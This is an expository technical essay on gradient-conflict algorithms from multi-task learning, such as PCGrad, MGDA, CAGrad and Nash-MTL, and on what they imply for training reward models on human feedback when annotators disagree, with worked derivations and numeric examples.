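# What multi-task learning research on conflicting gradients implies for training on disagreeing human feedback

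## Shared networks, gradients and human disagreement

Multi-task learning trains one neural network on several tasks at once, usually because the tasks have something in common. The tasks can require conflicting changes to the network, and researchers have spent years measuring this conflict and developing algorithms to handle it. Companies that train language models on human feedback seem to face a similar problem, since one model has to learn from many people who disagree about its answers. Whether findings from multi-task learning apply here depends on how both kinds of training work.

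### One network, several tasks

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training needs a loss, which measures how badly the network does on its examples: a network that puts a low probability on the right label has a high loss. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter grows. Together the entries form a direction, the one in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

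θ(new) = θ − η g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for a small positive step size. Training repeats this step many times, each time with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples.

The usual multi-task network has two parts. The shared parameters, often called the encoder, turn an input into an internal representation, and each task then has its own head, a small output layer that reads the representation and produces an answer to that task. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, write the training objective as a weighted sum of the task losses:

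L = w₁L₁(θ, φ₁) + w₂L₂(θ, φ₂) + … + wₖLₖ(θ, φₖ)

In this formula, θ covers only the shared parameters, φ₁ is the head of the first task, and the weights w are typically all set to one. Each head appears in a single term, so only its own task's gradient updates it. Gradients from different tasks can therefore conflict only on the shared parameters, which appear in every term.

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) makes the case for sharing a network between tasks. It argues that the training signals of related tasks carry information about the domain, and that a layer trained on all of them tends to learn features that generalize to new examples. In a simulated road-following problem, a network that also learned eight side tasks, such as locating the road's edges and centre, had 15.9% less steering error than the best network that learned steering alone, on the same images.

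### Conflict during training, harm afterwards

Two task gradients conflict, in the definition that Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, use, when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖) < 0

The sign matters because a small gradient descent step on task 1 alone changes task 2's loss by about −η(g₁ · g₂). If the dot product is negative, the step that improves task 1 increases task 2's loss.

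Ordinary training, however, steps against the sum of the tasks' gradients. Suppose a network has just two shared parameters, with g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The cosine is about −0.32, so the gradients conflict. Yet their sum is (1, 2), and a step against it lowers both losses, the first by 4η and the second by η. If the first gradient is tripled to (6, 3), the cosine is still −0.32, but the first gradient now dominates the sum, which becomes (5, 4). The same kind of step then lowers the first loss by 42η and raises the second by η.

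Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own". They expect damage when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss surface curves sharply, so that a step of normal length overshoots. Their algorithm, one of a family of similar methods, removes the conflicting component of the gradients before each step.

Negative transfer, as distinct from gradient conflict, means that a task ends up worse after joint training than after training by itself. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the test error with the other tasks' data minus the test error without it, so a positive gap means the extra data did harm. The cosine between two tasks' gradients can be computed at a single step of a single run, whereas the gap requires two finished runs and examples that neither network saw in training. *ForkMerge* (Jiang,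 Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak negative transfer, which a better choice of task weights might eliminate, from strong negative transfer, which persists at every positive weight on the other task.

A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients describes a training step and does not by itself show that the model will be worse, though much of the field treated conflict as the cause of negative transfer. In image classification experiments, Jiang and colleagues started each trial from the same half-trained network, took one joint step, and compared the cosine with the resulting gain or loss on held-out images. The two were not strongly correlated, and the harm was sometimes worse where the gradients agreed closely. Mueller and colleagues likewise found that heavier conflict went with poorer progress during training but had little or no correlation with performance on unseen data.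 Conflict can even help, as with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that can be regarded as a second task. Its gradient can oppose the main task's gradient, yet it may improve results on new examples because it discourages the network from memorising the old ones.

### From human comparisons to a reward model

Human feedback on language models mostly takes the form of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from such feedback. A team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons.

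Suppose a user describes a plan to open a bakery, gives some figures, and asks whether to resign from a salaried job. Answer A is a blunt no, because the projected sales do not cover the rent. Answer B is a cautious reply that sets out the risks, points out that much depends on savings, and suggests talking to an accountant. Two annotators, Ruth and Omar, read both answers. Ruth picks A and Omar picks B.

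A reward model has to make something of this. It is a language model with a new head, which produces a single number r for each answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The loss for one comparison is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). It is close to zero when the model scores the winner far above the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises relative to the winner's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

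The reward model then replaces the annotators. In the training loop that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The language model therefore learns about Ruth's and Omar's preferences only through the reward model.

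Reward models are usually trained on everyone's comparisons pooled together, with no record of who made which. If seven of ten annotators prefer the blunt bakery answer, the loss on that pair is lowest when the formula gives a 70% probability that the blunt answer is preferred, which means it scores ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, higher than the other. This describes the panel accurately, but reinforcement learning uses the score as a target, and the target favours bluntness for every user, including those who resemble the other three annotators. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling estimates one score, not a neutral "human preference", and what that score represents depends partly on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function.

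### Why Ruth and Omar disagree

This kind of disagreement is common. Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who supplied their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second group did so 77.3% of the time. Annotators choosing between two answers at random would agree 50% of the time. The disagreement could have three quite different causes.

One cause of disagreement is error or inattention. Omar may have skimmed the blunt answer, misread the instructions or pressed the wrong button. Kraus and Kroll (2025) call this noise in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, and reserve "signal" for disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. Noise also includes choices made without a preference, since an annotator who does not care which answer is better still has to choose.

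The prompt may also lack context. The bakery question leaves out whether the user has two years' savings or a family to support, and Ruth and Omar may each have imagined a different person. They might agree at once if they knew the facts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the user wanted.

Other disagreements reflect stable differences between people. Ruth may think that someone who asks for a verdict deserves one, while Omar may think a machine should not tell strangers what to do with their livelihoods. Each would choose the same way next month and on similar prompts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list several signs of a genuine preference: the person answers the same way when the question is repeated or reworded, the answer predicts what the person does, and it fits with their related attitudes.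 *Diverging Preferences* (2024) documents possible examples in preference data, ranging from how long an answer should be to when a model should refuse.

The boundaries are not always clear. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both annotators will answer consistently if retested, so their disagreement is stable and a learning algorithm can predict it. But they are answering different questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues would rather fix the question than model each interpretation.

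Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. If everyone on a panel has the same view of every pair but slips at random 16% of the time, two panellists agree when both are right or both slip, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. Two panellists drawn at random also agree 73% of the time if nobody slips but 16% of the panel consistently wants the opposite of what the rest want. A model can learn a great deal about individuals from the second panel but nothing from the first, where the disagreements are random.

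A retest would distinguish the two panels, because members of the second would always repeat their choices. Real people sometimes choose differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Missing context is an unlikely explanation, since participants were judging answers to their own queries. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a similar result from Abercrombie and colleagues, whose annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Ten people are a small sample, and none of these studies used the same material as Ouyang and colleagues. Still,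 people seem to disagree with themselves nearly as often as they disagree with each other, so a 73% agreement rate between people may not mean that their values differ.

Some of the disagreement also disappears when people discuss it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion can correct mistakes and supply missing facts, but it can also lead people to defer to a colleague, so the rise to 95% gives at best an upper estimate of how much of that small group's disagreement came from error or missing context.

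### Annotators as tasks

One way to handle disagreement is to use a multi-task network. In the models that Xu and Jurgens call task-based, each annotator counts as a task. All annotators share an encoder, each has a separate head, and the training loss adds up the errors on each person's own labels. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), the tasks may instead be clusters of annotators whose labels tend to agree. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses demographic groups. Most of this work concerns classification, such as deciding whether a post is toxic, but the same design suits a reward model. Ruth's and Omar's heads would each produce their own pair of scores for the bakery answers.

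With that change, the multi-task terms apply directly. Gradient conflict between Ruth and Omar means that the gradients of their losses on the shared encoder have a negative cosine. Negative transfer to Ruth means that the joint model predicts her unseen choices less well than a model trained only on her comparisons. The second definition is awkward in practice because one person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a decent model, so almost any form of sharing may beat that baseline. A pooled model is often a stronger baseline, and a joint model can beat Ruth's individual model but still do worse than the pooled one.

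The findings of multi-task research may not all hold when the tasks are people, mainly because ordinary tasks involve different questions about an input, while disagreeing annotators answer the same question differently. Steering direction and the position of the road's left edge are separate facts about an image, and a good enough network can get both right. But no single score can place the blunt answer both above and below the cautious one. Separate heads remove this contradiction at the output, but whether the annotators compete for the encoder depends on what they attend to. If Ruth rewards bluntness and Omar penalises it, both need the encoder to represent how blunt an answer is, so they have more in common than many pairs of ordinary tasks. If Ruth attends to the arithmetic about the rent and Omar to the tone, they would compete for the encoder much as ordinary tasks do.

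## Algorithms that alter conflicting gradients, and what is proved about them

If annotators do compete for a shared encoder, one remedy is to change how their gradients are combined at each training step, without changing the network. Multi-task researchers have proposed many rules for this. Most compute each task's gradient separately, merge the gradients into a single vector, and pass it to the usual training procedure. Their inventors reported better benchmark results than a plain sum gives, though later comparisons have disputed this. There are also proofs about where training with these rules ends up.

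In this section, g₁ and g₂ are the negatives of the two tasks' gradients. A step along the chosen vector v gives θ(new) = θ + ηv and lowers task i's loss by about η(gᵢ · v), or raises it if the dot product is negative. The merging formulas are the same with either sign.

The gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 2) conflict, since their cosine is −0.71, and g₂ is almost three times as long as g₁. A step along their sum, (−1, 2), raises the first loss by η and lowers the second by 6η. A step along (1, 2) is a better compromise, at least for task 1, because it lowers the first loss by η and the second by 2η.

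### Merging the gradients

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It checks the tasks in pairs. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each one the component that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

The same formula with the indices swapped gives g₂′. Pairs that do not conflict stay unchanged. In the example, g₁′ = (1, 0) + ¼(−2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to g₂. Similarly, g₂′ = (−2, 2) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 2), which is perpendicular to g₁. The update is their sum, (0.5, 2.5), which lowers the first loss by 0.5η and the second by 4η.

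A small PCGrad step never raises either loss when there are two tasks, but it can raise a loss when there are three or more. With three or more, PCGrad projects each gradient off the others one at a time, in random order. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) that the final update may still conflict with some task, and that which task depends on the order. Their method removes, in one step, everything in a conflicting gradient that lies in the span of all the other gradients, so the result cannot conflict with any of them, whatever the order.

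Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted an older method to deep networks, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) that Désidéri published in 2012. MGDA considers every weighted average of the task gradients, a set that geometers call the convex hull, and takes the shortest vector in it. For two tasks the candidates are v = w g₁ + (1 − w) g₂, and the best weight has a closed form, cut off at 0 and 1:

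w = ((g₂ − g₁) · g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

Here w = 10/13 and v = (4/13, 6/13), which lowers both losses by the same amount, 4η/13. The candidates for v lie on the line segment between the tips of g₁ and g₂. The shortest candidate here meets that segment at a right angle, so it has the same dot product with both gradients. Its direction is also the one in which the worst-off task gains most per unit of step length. When the point on the segment nearest the origin is one of its ends, MGDA follows the smaller gradient.

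CAGrad ("conflict-averse gradient descent") stays closer to the ordinary average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, draw a ball around the average gradient g₀ and pick the vector inside it that does most for the worst-off task:

maximise the smallest gᵢ · v, subject to ‖v − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The user sets c before training. At c = 0 the rule is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows without limit the direction approaches MGDA's. In the example, g₀ = (−0.5, 1). With c = 0.5, task 1 is worse off than task 2 everywhere in the ball, so CAGrad shifts g₀ as far as it can along g₁, to (0.06, 1). The first loss then falls by 0.06η and the second by 1.88η. If c were below about 0.45, the first loss would still rise, so CAGrad does not always prevent a task's loss from rising.

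*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) changes only the lengths of the gradients. It gives each task loss a weight, measures the length of each weighted gradient, and adjusts the weights during training to bring task i's gradient length closer to a target, Ḡ · rᵢ^α. Ḡ is the average gradient length over the tasks, rᵢ is above 1 for a task whose loss has fallen less than the others', and the exponent α controls how strongly the rule favours these slow tasks. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes the aim as having the network learn all tasks at an equal pace. With α = 0, every task has the same target length, and in the example task 1 would need 2.83 times the weight of task 2.

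Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, derive a rule called Nash-MTL from John Nash's theory of bargaining. The update is v = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, with weights that satisfy aᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · v), so a task that gains little from the update gets a large weight. This maximises the product of the tasks' gains, and multiplying one task's loss by ten doesn't change the direction of the update. An annotator who supplied ten times as many labels as anyone else would therefore get no extra influence from their larger total loss. With two tasks, the update points in the direction found by scaling both gradients to length one and adding them. In the example, GradNorm's equal lengths give the same direction.

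All of these updates are weighted sums of g₁ and g₂. For example, PCGrad's update of (0.5, 2.5) equals 3g₁ + 1.25g₂. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the task gradients, by random factors when there are more than two tasks. These algorithms differ from an ordinary weighted sum in that they recompute the weights at every step. The table compares them for steps of the same length.

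| Rule | Weight on task 1 relative to task 2 | Fall in loss 1 per unit of step | Fall in loss 2 per unit of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.00 | −0.45 | 2.68 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 2.12 | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| PCGrad | 2.40 | 0.20 | 1.57 |
| Nash-MTL, or GradNorm with equal lengths | 2.83 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| MGDA | 3.33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In this example, any relative weight between 2 and 4 lowers both losses, so many updates avoid harming either task. Among these, the rules that lower task 1's loss more lower the total loss less. When each task represents a person, choosing a rule partly means deciding how much one person should give up for another.

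### Where training stops

Ordinary gradient descent stops where the gradient of the summed loss is zero. Several of the altered rules can stop earlier, at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step lowers every task's loss at once. At such a point, the task gradients sum to zero under some set of non-negative weights that add up to one. A point is Pareto-optimal if no other parameters, near or far, improve one task without making another worse. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal, because stationarity depends only on the gradients at that point.

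A network with a single parameter shows how weak a condition Pareto stationarity is. Let L₁ = θ² and L₂ = 3(θ − 1)². Anywhere between 0 and 1, decreasing θ lowers L₁ and raises L₂, and increasing θ does the opposite. Every point in that interval is therefore Pareto-stationary, but only θ = 0.75 minimizes the summed loss.

Désidéri proved that MGDA's shortest vector either is zero, in which case the parameters are already Pareto-stationary, or lowers every loss. MGDA therefore stops at the first Pareto-stationary point it reaches. In the one-parameter example, it stays at 0.2 if it starts there, ends at 0 if it starts at −1, and ends at 1 if it starts at 2. The guarantee does not specify which compromise MGDA reaches, and this may depend on the starting parameters. Kurin and colleagues add that MGDA can stop anywhere the plain sum can stop and at many other points. When they trained a network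 on 40 facial attributes, the summed gradient was larger late in training under MGDA than under the plain sum.

That theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. MGDA uses the same noisy estimates to choose its weights and to compute the weighted sum, so the errors may not average out. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites a 2022 demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge under these conditions. Later papers that extend the theory include *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024) and *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026).

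Yu and colleagues analyze PCGrad on two convex (bowl-shaped) losses, assuming that the gradient of the summed loss changes at a rate of at most L and that the step size is at most 1/L. Training then reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, with a cosine of −1. At such a point each projection removes the whole gradient, so the update is zero. With only one parameter, conflicting gradients are always exactly opposed, so PCGrad would also stay at 0.2. Yu and colleagues argue that batch noise makes a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely in a real network. This seems fair, but their bound also weakens as the cosine approaches −1. Without convexity, they get a similar result, except that training reaches an approximately stationary point of the summed loss instead of its minimum.

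Their extension to more than two tasks is less convincing. It assumes that PCGrad's update always stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum, which is much of what needs to be proved. The proof also assumes that PCGrad's update is at most as long as the plain sum, but in the running example it is longer (2.55 against 2.24). The method of Zhu and colleagues is proved to converge for any number of tasks, but only to a Pareto-stationary point.

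CAGrad has the clearest guarantee of reaching a stationary point of the average loss. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradients change at a bounded rate H, that the average loss has a lower bound, and that the step size is at most 1/H. If c is below 1, the gradient of the average loss then shrinks to zero, although the bound on how long this takes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c²). If c is 1 or more, CAGrad is only guaranteed to reach some Pareto-stationary point. In the one-parameter example with c = 0.5, CAGrad halves each step but still moves the parameter from 0.2 to 0.75, and the first loss rises throughout.

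No algorithm could avoid that rise and still reach 0.75. Once the parameters are Pareto-stationary, lowering the average loss further raises the loss on some task. MGDA stops there, which leaves the compromise to chance, while CAGrad continues to lower the average loss. If people who like blunt answers hold 70% of the weight in that average, CAGrad may take a different path from plain training, but it ends at a point that is no better for the other 30%.

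Nash-MTL, like MGDA, has a guarantee about Pareto-stationary points. Navon and colleagues prove that its losses converge to their values at such a point, which is Pareto-optimal if the losses are convex. The proof assumes that the task gradients are linearly independent until training reaches a Pareto-stationary point, meaning that no gradient is a linear combination of the others. Two identical tasks violate this assumption, and two annotators who nearly always agree might come close to violating it. GradNorm has no comparable theorem, and Liu and colleagues class it among reweighting methods that are mostly heuristics.

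### When one PCGrad step is better than a plain step

Yu and colleagues expect damage when conflict coincides with unequal gradient lengths and high curvature, and a second theorem makes this precise for two tasks. It concerns a single step. PCGrad leaves the summed loss no higher than a plain step of the same size η would if

- cos(g₁, g₂) ≤ −Φ, where Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)
- ℓ ≥ ξL, where ξ = (1 − cos²(g₁, g₂)) ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²
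- η ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξL)

The first line depends on both how strongly the gradients conflict and how much their lengths differ. Φ is 1 when the gradients have equal length and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other, so the more their lengths differ, the milder the conflict can be and still meet the condition. In the second line, ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature of the summed loss along the plain step, and L is the upper bound introduced earlier. The third line requires a long step.

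When two tasks' gradients conflict and one is much larger, a step along their sum increases the loss on the task with the smaller gradient. If the loss surface is nearly linear, the summed loss still falls by about the predicted amount. But where the surface curves, the task with the larger gradient improves less than predicted and the other task worsens more. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter problem in which Adam, a standard optimizer, stalls in a narrow valley.

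The running example meets the first condition, since its cosine is −0.71 and Φ is 0.63. But ξ is 1.3, and ℓ can never exceed L, so the second condition fails whatever the curvature. If g₂ were ten times longer, ξ would drop to 0.55 and the condition could hold. Two gradients can therefore conflict and differ threefold in length without meeting the theorem's conditions for an advantage from PCGrad.

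The third condition limits the result further because it implies a step of at least 2/L. That is twice the longest step the convergence theorem allows, so the two theorems never apply to the same step. A plain gradient step of that length no longer lowers the summed loss. The result therefore compares PCGrad with a step that was already too long, and a smaller learning rate might have been enough. PCGrad may still help, though, because curvature varies during training and a learning rate that suits most of a run may be too high in places.

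An appendix adds a second case in which PCGrad does better, where the gradients conflict less and the steps are short. PCGrad's advantage there comes from its longer update, because the plain sum of the gradients already gives the direction that lowers the summed loss fastest per unit of length. Using the plain sum with a higher learning rate would have a similar effect.

### Which compromises fixed weights can reach

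All these algorithms are weighted sums with changing weights, so well-chosen fixed weights might achieve the same results. A model that minimizes a weighted sum of the losses, with positive weights, is Pareto-optimal. It is less obvious whether every Pareto-optimal model can be reached this way with some choice of weights.

Suppose a network could become only one of three models, with losses on two tasks of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). The third is Pareto-optimal, since neither of the others beats it on both tasks. But no fixed weights select it, because with weights w and 1 − w its weighted loss is always 6, while the better of the other two has a weighted loss of at most 5. This cannot happen when the set of achievable losses is convex, or when every loss is convex, but neither condition is guaranteed for neural networks.

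Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out exactly which results fixed task weights can reach in a simple network. The network has one shared linear layer with q hidden units, a linear head for each of k tasks, and squared-error losses on the same inputs. If q is at least k, all tasks can reach their best fit at once, with any positive weights. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the hidden units. The achievable results then form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, and a balanced optimum can lie at a point where surfaces meet, which no fixed weights can reach.

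They solved the two extreme cases, q = 1 and q = k − 1. With one hidden unit, fixed weights reach every Pareto-optimal point if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Flipping is allowed because a task's head can reverse the sign of the shared feature. Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. It always holds for two tasks, but for many tasks with predictions drawn at random, the probability that it holds shrinks roughly exponentially in k².

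Annotators are not random in this sense. If all their judgements correlate positively, the condition for one unit holds without any flips. But for q = k − 1, the condition applies to the inverse of the correlation matrix, and three or more annotators with equal positive correlations fail it. Broad agreement among annotators is therefore not enough to tell whether fixed weights will suffice.

To test the theory, Hu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden unit to predict three robot-arm torques, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered around models that did well on one or two tasks. MGDA, with exact gradients, found a balanced solution that none of the weightings had reached. This is a real advantage, but the network was very small. The analysis does not cover intermediate widths or nonlinear networks, and it does not prove that MGDA can reach every compromise.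 For a reward model with thousands of hidden units and a separate head for each of 40 annotators, the case with enough units for every annotator looks more relevant, at least for fitting the training data.

A simple way around the limitation is to train two networks and choose between them at random for each input. In the three-model example, choosing between the first two models with equal probability gives expected losses of (5, 5), better than the balanced model's (6, 6). Hu and colleagues show that with such mixtures, fixed weights can reach every achievable average compromise. However, a user might reasonably object to a reward model that chooses at random between two people's standards.

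### The cost of separate gradients

Training on the plain sum adds the task losses first, so each step needs only one backward pass, which computes the gradient by working back through the network. An algorithm that compares task gradients generally needs a backward pass for each task and must store the results. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad roughly 35 times slower than the plain sum on the 40 facial attributes. On 50 simulated robot tasks, training with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

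Several shortcuts reduce computation time. Sener and Koltun compute MGDA's weights from gradients with respect to the encoder's output, which one backward pass computes for all tasks. This cut training on the facial attributes from 429.9 hours to 16.1 without loss of accuracy, and their guarantee still holds under an additional assumption about the encoder. The same shortcut badly hurt Nash-MTL's performance, so Navon and colleagues recompute its weights only occasionally. On ten robot tasks, recomputing them every 100 steps reduced the time per training episode from 40.7 seconds to 7.9, close to the 7.3 seconds for the plain sum, while the success rate fell from 91% to 87%. CAGrad can use a random subset of tasks at each step and keep its convergence guarantee.

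Treating each annotator as a task greatly increases the memory and computation needed. For a reward model with seven billion parameters, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so separate gradients would take 560 gigabytes for 40 annotators and 14 terabytes for a thousand. PCGrad would also have to compare 780 pairs of annotators in the first case and about half a million in the second. Training only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, would reduce the memory needed but not the number of pairs.

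A batch of 64 comparisons contains at most 64 annotators, which limits the computation per step. But each annotator's gradient is then computed from only one or two comparisons. If Ruth's and Omar's gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad will project each one to remove the conflict, even though the conflict may reflect the prompts they happened to judge more than any lasting difference between them.

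## What theory predicts when people label the same input differently

When Ruth and Omar choose different answers from the same pair, their gradients conflict because of the disagreement itself, which is a more basic cause than the mix of prompts in a batch. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) calls it a "preference conflict" when two training objectives label a pair differently, and attributes conflicting gradient updates to such pairs. When the labels come from two people instead of two objectives, we can use the Bradley-Terry formula and elementary calculus to derive exactly how their gradients conflict.

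### A derivation for two annotators

Let d = r(A) − r(B) be the difference between the scores of the two bakery answers. Ruth chose the blunt answer, A, so her loss is −log sigmoid(d). Omar chose B, so his is −log sigmoid(−d). The derivatives with respect to d are:

Ruth: sigmoid(d) − 1

Omar: sigmoid(d)

The derivative of Ruth's loss with respect to d is always negative, and Omar's is always positive. By the chain rule, each person's gradient on the model's parameters is this derivative times the gradient of d, which is the same vector for both. Their gradients therefore point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, at every value of d and in a network of any size. Only their lengths change. At d = 0, both derivatives have a magnitude of 0.5. At d = 3, Ruth's has a magnitude of 0.05 and Omar's 0.95, because the model already predicts Ruth's choice well.

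Now suppose that 70% of a panel chooses A. The average derivative is

0.7 (sigmoid(d) − 1) + 0.3 sigmoid(d) = sigmoid(d) − 0.7

Pooled training stops where this is zero, at sigmoid(d) = 0.7, or d = 0.85, the lead calculated earlier. The conflict remains at that point. Out of ten people, seven give labels that push d up with a strength of 0.3 each, and three give labels that push it down with a strength of 0.7 each, so the two sides cancel.

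Extra capacity does not help, because the loss on this pair depends on the network only through d, and no value of d brings the average loss below 0.61. A wider network can resolve conflicts between ordinary tasks that share too few hidden units, but this conflict ends only if the model receives information that distinguishes the two judgements. That could be the annotator's identity or, if Ruth and Omar had imagined different users, the missing fact about the user's savings.

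*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes an even split, in which one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one. A pooled model gives the two answers nearly equal scores and satisfies neither user. With an uneven split, the model fits the minority's preferences worse as training proceeds. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) observed this in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In two small language models, the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew on the majority's comparisons but stayed negative and kept falling on the minority's. When the two groups disagree about the same pair, their margins are d and −d, so one can rise only if the other falls.

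### Conflict-averse algorithms on a disputed pair

Suppose the 70% who prefer A form one task and the 30% who prefer B form another. Their gradients are exactly opposed, as in the earlier one-parameter example, so PCGrad and MGDA both give an update of zero.

Both algorithms therefore leave the model where it started. If the untrained model happens to put the blunt answer three points ahead of the cautious one, that lead remains after training, as would a lead for the cautious answer. The model's initial parameters therefore determine which group's preference it follows.

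Batch noise, which Yu and colleagues expect to prevent this kind of stall, cannot do so on a single disputed pair, because sampling different people changes the lengths of the gradients but leaves them on the same line. Resolving the conflict separately in different parts of the network, as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) does for language models, would not help either, because if two vectors are exactly opposed, so are their components in any block of parameters.

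CAGrad does move, but any step along the average gradient g₀ harms one of the groups, so it takes the shortest update it can, (1 − c)g₀. With c = 0.5, its steps are again half as long as those of plain training, and it ends at the same d = 0.85, so it delays the minority's loss without reducing it.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) calls similar stagnation in language models trained on several preferences at once "an artifact of rigid conflict avoidance". Its algorithm accepts an update that harms one preference if the dominant coalition gains enough. This ends the stagnation, but on the bakery pair the larger group would presumably decide the outcome, much as it does with the plain sum.

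### Defining a task assigns votes

Suppose the panel splits 90 to 10 in favour of the blunt answer. If the loss counts each person equally, training ends at sigmoid(d) = 0.9, with the blunt answer 2.2 points ahead. If the loss instead treats each group as a task and gives the two average losses equal weight, the derivative is sigmoid(d) − 0.5 and the scores end up equal. This weighting gives each member of the small group nine times as much influence as each member of the large one. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards bluntness in the first case, but not towards either answer in the second.

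The designers could also split the small group into two tasks, one for people who worry about the user's family and one for people who distrust advice from machines. With three equally weighted tasks, training ends at sigmoid(d) = 1/3, and the cautious answer wins, although nobody has changed their mind. The usual pooled loss instead weights every comparison equally, so someone who labels 500 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels 50. The choice of tasks is mostly a technical matter in ordinary multi-task learning, but when the tasks represent people, it also determines how much each person's opinion counts.

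Discarding the minority's labels can remove the gradient conflict. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. After such a vote, every label on the bakery pair favours the blunt answer, so the gradients all point in the same direction and d can grow without limit.

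### Batches with many comparisons

An annotator's gradient normally covers many comparisons, most of which other people would judge the same way, so two annotators' total gradients are not exactly opposed. Suppose Ruth and Omar label the same set of pairs, and each pair's score difference d has a gradient of the same length, perpendicular to all the others. At the start of training every d is zero, so every comparison has a weight of 0.5. The cosine between Ruth's and Omar's gradients is the share of pairs they agree on minus the share they dispute. With 73% agreement, about the rate that Ouyang and colleagues found, the cosine is 0.46, which is positive, so the gradients do not conflict.

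The cosine between Ruth's and Omar's gradients falls as training proceeds. As the model learns the pairs they agree on, the gradients from those pairs shrink. On the disputed pairs, d stays at zero, so the two gradients stay opposed and do not shrink. The cosine reaches zero when the preferred answer leads by about 0.83 points on the agreed pairs, and −0.95 when it leads by three points. The conflict is then severe because the model has learned what Ruth and Omar agree on. These numbers will differ in practice, because real prompts share parameters and annotators rarely label exactly the same pairs. But a strongly negative cosine late in training may partly reflect a good fit on the pairs where annotators agree.

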